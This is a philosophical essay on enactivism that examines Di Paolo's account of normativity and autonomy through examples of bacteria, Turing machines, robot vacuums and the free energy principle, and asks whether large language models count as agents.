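If a poison excited the same receptors as sugar, a bacterium would swim toward it, take it in and die. The question is whether the bacterium would have been wrong about anything.

The bacterium had no false belief. To have one, it would need a state that represented the chemical as sugar, and we could just as well say that the state represents whatever excites the receptor, in which case it was accurate throughout. The same problem arose with the frog. Appealing to viability doesn't solve it, because facts about what keeps a cell alive don't settle which description is correct any better than facts about what kept its ancestors alive.

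The bacterium's behaviour could still have failed. Di Paolo holds that behaviour succeeds or fails by a norm that comes from the organism's own self-maintenance, and swimming towards the poison failed by that norm. This failure is distinct from the cell's death. A cell that a current sweeps into the poison while it is swimming away also dies, but its behaviour hasn't failed in the same way. Another cell might waste effort chasing a harmless look-alike that it can't digest, and its behaviour would have failed even though it survived.

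Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, deny that there is any norm here for the bacterium to break. They rely on an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has done well at adding small numbers is asked for 1000 + 2 and answers 1004. He insists that he is going on as before, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000" and so on. His interpretation fits every example he has seen. If following a rule only meant acting on your own interpretation of it, he would be right, and so would anyone who gave a different answer.

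They think sense-making has the same defect. Each organism responds in its own way, and whatever it does counts as the sense it makes, so it cannot make a mistake. A real norm requires a difference between what seems right to an agent and what is right. They add that the agent must be able to become aware of this difference, and that it gains this awareness by being initiated into social practices. After that it can follow rules on its own.

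The objection that a bacterium can't be mistaken doesn't work against Di Paolo. The poison kills the cell however the cell responds, so the response doesn't determine whether the chemical is good for it. If approaching a chemical is the closest a cell comes to the chemical seeming right, then the poison seemed right to the cell that approached it, even though it was harmful.

The demand for awareness is harder to meet. Suppose the poison slowly drains the cell's energy, and the falling energy changes how the cell swims, so that it leaves in time. This is plausible because, in the research that Di Paolo and Thompson cite, cells stopped moving towards any of the attractants studied when another chemical they could metabolise was present, which suggests that metabolism influences where they go. The escaping cell has corrected its course without recognising a mistake. Heras-Escribano and colleagues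 can say that it only reacted twice, first to the receptor and then to the loss of energy.

They apply their standard to people as well, saying that we can't judge a two-year-old who repeats swear words by a norm the child knows nothing about. That seems right for swearing, which is wrong only because of a social rule, but much less plausible for a two-year-old who reaches for a cup and misses. That child has failed at something, whether or not anyone has taught it what failure is. If so, some standards of success don't depend on social practices, though it remains open whether a bacterium's swimming is enough like reaching for a cup to have such standards.

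Hutto and Myin can accept nearly all of this. They too can say that the swimming failed, because it didn't do what selection had favoured it for, and they agree with Di Paolo that the cell didn't misrepresent anything. The disagreement over whether the bacterium's world has "meaning" is largely verbal in the ordinary poisoning case.

Di Paolo would disagree with Hutto and Myin about a response produced by a new mutation. Suppose a cell is born with a mutation that makes it turn away from the poison as its energy falls, which none of its ancestors did. For Di Paolo, the turn already succeeds by the cell's own norm. For Hutto and Myin, the response has no function of its own yet, because selection hasn't had a chance to favour it. They might say that it gets its function from older machinery for avoiding harm. But if the cell has no such machinery, they have to treat the first escape as luck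 and the same movement in its distant descendants as directed, which is awkward. Di Paolo avoids this result only if the cell's need to keep itself going sets a standard for what it does, which Villalobos and Ward dispute.

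## Turing machines, language models and the charge of an arbitrary biological bar

An engineer could build a robot that backs away from loud noises and hides under the furniture until the room is quiet. In 2005 Di Paolo argued that a machine may act frightened without being frightened. In his view, whether it is frightened depends on how it is organised, not on how convincingly it behaves. He left open whether a machine without a metabolism could be frightened.

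Critics suspect that Di Paolo's bar for agency is arbitrary. If a machine doesn't count as an agent only because it isn't alive, he has assumed the link between life and agency that he was supposed to explain. If it doesn't count because its processes don't keep one another going, a machine whose processes did so should count as one, whatever it is made of.

### Whether the bar is metabolism

Di Paolo's *Homeostatic Adaptation to Inversion of the Visual Field* (2000) describes his experiments with simulated two-wheeled robots that steered towards lights. Artificial selection had favoured robots that both reached the lights and kept the activity of their artificial neurons within a middle range. The connections between neurons changed only when activity left that range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors. At first the robots drove away from the lights, but the swap also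 pushed neural activity out of range, so the connections began to change. In time the robots steered towards lights again, although selection had never prepared them for the swap.

These robots are more impressive than Ashby's homeostat but have the same limitation, because the experimenter chose the range they keep to.

Habits come closer to what Di Paolo wants. Each time a smoker lights up after coffee, the act strengthens the tendency to do it again, and the habit weakens if the smoker stops acting on it. So a habit can sustain itself, or fail to, without a metabolism of its own. Di Paolo gave another example in a podcast interview that Hiott published as *Autonomy, Autopoiesis & the Enactive Approach*. Two people meet in a narrow corridor, step to the same side, then both step to the other, and keep blocking each other although each wants to stop. He said that the interaction briefly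 has an autonomous organisation but isn't an agent. He also said that people need an organic body before they can act in the world or take part in social life, but that this is only "chronology" and matters less than how these sides of a person go on to change each other.

If steps in a corridor can have an autonomous organisation, autonomy can't require metabolism. Still, the people taking the steps are alive, and so is the smoker. Di Paolo's remark about chronology concerns how human beings develop, so it doesn't settle whether a machine could begin with the habits, without an organic body.

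In a 2025 dissertation, Henrique Gonçalves describes the autopoietic branch of enactivism as a radical, biologically grounded form of functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of what its parts do, not what they are made of. Gonçalves disputes the usual view that enactivism is fundamentally incompatible with functionalism, mental representation and computation. If Di Paolo's bar is organisational, the functionalist label fits him better than many enactivists would like. It would be a demanding functionalism, though, because the parts would have to help keep the whole system from disintegrating.

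### A Turing machine that closes on itself

If organisation is what counts, a computer might have the right kind. *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* (Villalobos and Dewhurst, 2017) argues that a physical Turing machine does. Alan Turing described the machine in 1936, modelling it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Its head reads a symbol from a tape and then, following fixed rules, erases or writes a symbol, moves along the tape or changes its internal state.

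Enactivists had rejected computational theories of mind partly because computing seemed to require inner representations. Villalobos and Dewhurst avoid this problem by adopting a "mechanistic" account of computation that Gualtiero Piccinini and others have developed. On this account, a machine computes if it transforms its states according to rules, whether or not those states represent anything. For example, a machine that replaces every 0 with a 1 is computing even if the digits stand for nothing.

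From the psychologist Andrew Wells they take the idea that the tape is the machine's environment, just as the paper is part of the calculating person's environment. Suppose the head reads a 0, replaces it with a 1 and moves one square along. What it reads next depends on that move, and if it returns to the first square, it will read the 1 it wrote. The machine's actions therefore affect what it reads, which affects what it does next, forming a loop. A machine that read one tape and wrote on another would have no such loop, because its writing would never affect its reading. Similarly, a thermostat has no loop if its sensor is in one house and its radiator in another, but if both are in the same house, the air warmed by the radiator affects the sensor.

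Villalobos and Dewhurst conclude that the Turing machine is operationally closed. They also say that it determines its own behaviour, but, as Villalobos and Ward had argued, every physical system does that, so their case depends mainly on closure.

Di Paolo doesn't appear to have answered their paper, but the definition he and Thompson had published in 2014 provides a reply, because it requires processes that keep one another going. The symbol the head writes influences what the head reads later, but it doesn't keep the head able to read. If the motor jams, the sensor keeps reading the same square as long as it has power. The tape and the head therefore form a loop of influence, which is much easier to build than a loop in which each part keeps the other going.

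The critics took the easier version of closure from Thompson's account of the loop between sensing and moving, and they are right that a computer can have this kind of closure.

Villalobos and Dewhurst then take up the stricter requirement, precariousness. Designers normally keep a computer's power supply independent of its results, so a wrong answer doesn't cut off the electricity. Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical fuel and computes where to find more of it, so its computations and its fuel supply depend on each other. They claim only that such a machine would have some degree of precarious autonomy, or something close to it, and they leave aside whether it would have norms or purposes. Dewhurst went further on the iCog blog, writing that a machine that also maintained its own physical structure would be precarious in just the sense that living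 systems are.

Dewhurst is probably right about that machine. If its parts wore out unless its own activity renewed them, Di Paolo would have little reason to exclude it, and the charge of arbitrariness would be fair if he did. But the machine would qualify because it maintained itself, and computing would matter only as a means to that, so an ordinary desktop computer would be no closer to qualifying.

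In *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate*, Casper and Artese (2022) doubt that enactivism and computation are so easily compatible. They were mainly responding to a companion paper in which Villalobos and Dewhurst defended computation without representation. They object that Maturana and Varela's original theory had no place for purposes, whereas later enactivists set out to explain norms, so a computer that fits the old theory may not fit the new one. They also object that mechanistic explanations divide a system into parts and identify what each part does, while enactivists explain cognition by the continuing interaction of an organism with its surroundings. Finally, they ask what computation can still offer without representation, which was supposed to explain how people think about absent or imaginary things. They consider the combination "problematic at best", though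 they don't call it impossible.

Most of these objections concern whether computation can explain cognition. Villalobos and Dewhurst's claim about the Turing machine was narrower, and they say that enactivists may have other reasons to deny that minds compute. The objection about norms does apply to their claim, because Di Paolo intends autonomy to be the source of norms, and a closed loop in which nothing is better or worse for the machine isn't what he was trying to define.

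### A robot vacuum with a low battery

Nobody has built Dewhurst's self-maintaining machine, but household robot vacuums are similar to his fuel-seeking one. A robot vacuum cleans until its battery falls to, say, 15 per cent and then drives to its dock to recharge. W. Grey Walter, whose robots Dewhurst offers as inspiration, built machines around 1950 that returned to a lit hutch to recharge.

On a literal reading of Di Paolo and Thompson's 2014 definition, the vacuum seems to contain a small network that is both closed and precarious. Driving to the dock lets it charge, and charging lets it keep driving. While the owner is away, nothing else will keep either process going. The vacuum may even look adaptive if its software estimates how fast the battery is draining and turns it back earlier when the dock is far away.

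If Di Paolo objected that the vacuum doesn't make its own wheels or chips, he would also exclude habits, one of his favourite examples, because a smoker's habit doesn't make the smoker's neurons. A better objection would be that a smoker's habit weakens with disuse, while the vacuum's tendency to recharge doesn't. If its owner charges it after a year in a cupboard with a flat battery, it will head for the dock at 15 per cent exactly as before. Although its battery charge is precarious, its tendency to seek charge isn't, because the docking instructions stay in its memory whether or not it ever uses them.

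The vacuum's ability to restart doesn't settle the matter by itself, since some bacteria survive for years as spores with almost no metabolism and then start growing again. Unlike the vacuum, a revived bacterium must keep rebuilding itself or die. Whether a dormant spore is autonomous is an awkward question for Di Paolo.

Engineers could redesign the vacuum so that its ability to find the dock faded unless it kept docking successfully. If a line of code produced the fading, Di Paolo could say what he says about cellular automata, that the rules would run the same without the pattern they produce. That answer would no longer work if the memory itself decayed physically and each successful docking renewed it. He would then have to accept that a plastic and silicon machine had a rudimentary autonomy, or say what else it lacked. To the extent that he would accept this, his bar for autonomy looks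 organisational rather than biological.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle provides another argument that the ordinary vacuum already does what a bacterium does. According to the principle, we can describe anything that stays distinct from its surroundings as reducing a quantity called free energy, which in effect keeps it within the states it typically occupies. Some of the principle's supporters see it as a mathematical complement to enactivism. On that view, the vacuum keeping its battery between 15 and 100 per cent might be a very simple case of adaptivity.

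Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) reject this partnership in *Laying Down a Forking Path*. As they understand it, the principle assumes a steady state, in which matter and energy flow through a system but the probability of finding it in any given state doesn't change over time. An adaptive agent modifies the conditions of its own coupling with the world, and this can change which variables matter and which laws govern them. A child who learns to read, for example, starts responding to differences between marks on paper that previously didn't matter to the child. It would be odd to describe this as a return to the child's usual states.

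The argument is persuasive about human development but weaker about the simplest cases. A hungry bacterium that swims to food and restores its energy seems to be returning to a typical state. To separate it from the vacuum, Di Paolo needs his older point that the bacterium's range of viable states comes from its own self-production. His allies are less hostile to Friston's approach than he is. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) call it "relatively consistent" with their view of a person as a network of habits, though they acknowledge others' severe objections.

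### Language models

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Barandiaran and Almendros assess these models against three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out in 2009. The conclusions about language models are Barandiaran and Almendros's, not Di Paolo's.

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
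|---|---|---|
| Individuality: it produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings | Met, because metabolism makes the cell and its membrane | Not met, because people and outside equipment keep it running |
| Normativity: its own upkeep makes some things good or bad for it | Met, because nutrients sustain it and poisons destroy it | Not met, because its developers choose what counts as an error |
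| Interactional asymmetry: it regulates its dealings with its surroundings by those norms | Met, because it swims towards sugar | Partly met, because it waits for a prompt but its own output then steers it |

On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same whatever it is processing. They are more generous about asymmetry, since each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, and developers can add memory, planning and access to other software. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue a goal.

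Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but models that reason at length before answering often correct their mistakes unprompted. They also reported that agents built on language models scored far below humans on tests of practical tasks. By late 2026 such agents regularly complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, describe chatbots whose conversation is superficially indistinguishable from a person's, and agents that manage calendars and prepare presentations.

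Barandiaran and Almendros recall that embodied approaches, including that of *The Embodied Mind*, held that open conversation draws on a bodily common sense that programmers could not spell out. Progress in language models counts against this claim, since programs without living bodies now converse very well. It also makes it harder to call the models merely reactive, because an agent that works for hours is mostly responding to what it has already done.

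It doesn't affect the verdicts on individuality and normativity. An agent that spends a day writing software isn't maintaining itself, and a mistake in the software doesn't threaten it. One could object that a model's survival does depend on what it does, because developers withdraw models that perform badly. But the developers withdraw them for their own reasons, much as an owner throws out a vacuum that leaves dirt behind. A baby also depends on other people, but its own cells are also keeping it alive.

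No test score could overturn these verdicts. This follows from what Di Paolo said about the frightened robot, though it may seem suspicious. If being an agent depends on how something is organised, we have to examine its organisation, and we learn little about that from better performance.

Birhane and McGann (2024) make a different argument, about language itself. They say that strong claims about what the models can do assume that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture, and that data could contain all of it. On their enactive view, language is something people do, and it involves embodiment, participation and precariousness, all of which the models lack. They illustrate this with "algospeak", the altered vocabulary people use online to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". A model can learn the word but has nothing to lose by using it, while a person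 may lose an account or an audience if the moderation system detects it.

Their point about risk supports the conclusion about normativity. Their point about completeness is less damaging to the models, because no human speaker has a complete grasp of a language either, and people can still talk.

Froese, who defended enactivism against Hutto and Myin, thinks his own side has more to explain. Enactivists had long thought that the kind of linguistic competence language models show was impossible without a living being's perspective. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that either language models make sense of things without a biological body, or this competence doesn't require sense-making.

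By Di Paolo's definition, current language models don't make sense of anything, because they don't evaluate anything by what it means for their own continuation. He would have to concede that a system can produce fluent language without sense-making, and so that fluency is no longer good evidence of it. This doesn't show that language could have arisen without sense-making, because the models learned from text written by people who had bodies, needs and reasons for writing.

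Cuffari and colleagues answer along these lines, describing the models as "phantoms of our own languaging". They say that the models' output has the structure of purposeful speech because it derives from the speech of purposeful people. They also deny that talking to a chatbot is "participatory sense-making", Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo's term for how people make meaning together. That requires at least two autonomous participants. In their view the human user does the extra work, much as people who use automated insulin systems sometimes speak on the device's behalf. This explains why a conversation with a chatbot can feel genuine, but not how the chatbot produces an apt reply to a question nobody has asked before. Explaining that requires looking at how the model works.

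Cuffari wrote *Linguistic Bodies* with Di Paolo, and Barandiaran is among his closest collaborators, but Di Paolo did not co-write either of their papers on language models. He doesn't appear to have published a view on these models himself. His definitions commit him to denying that present models are agents, but they don't commit him to any limit on what the models can write.
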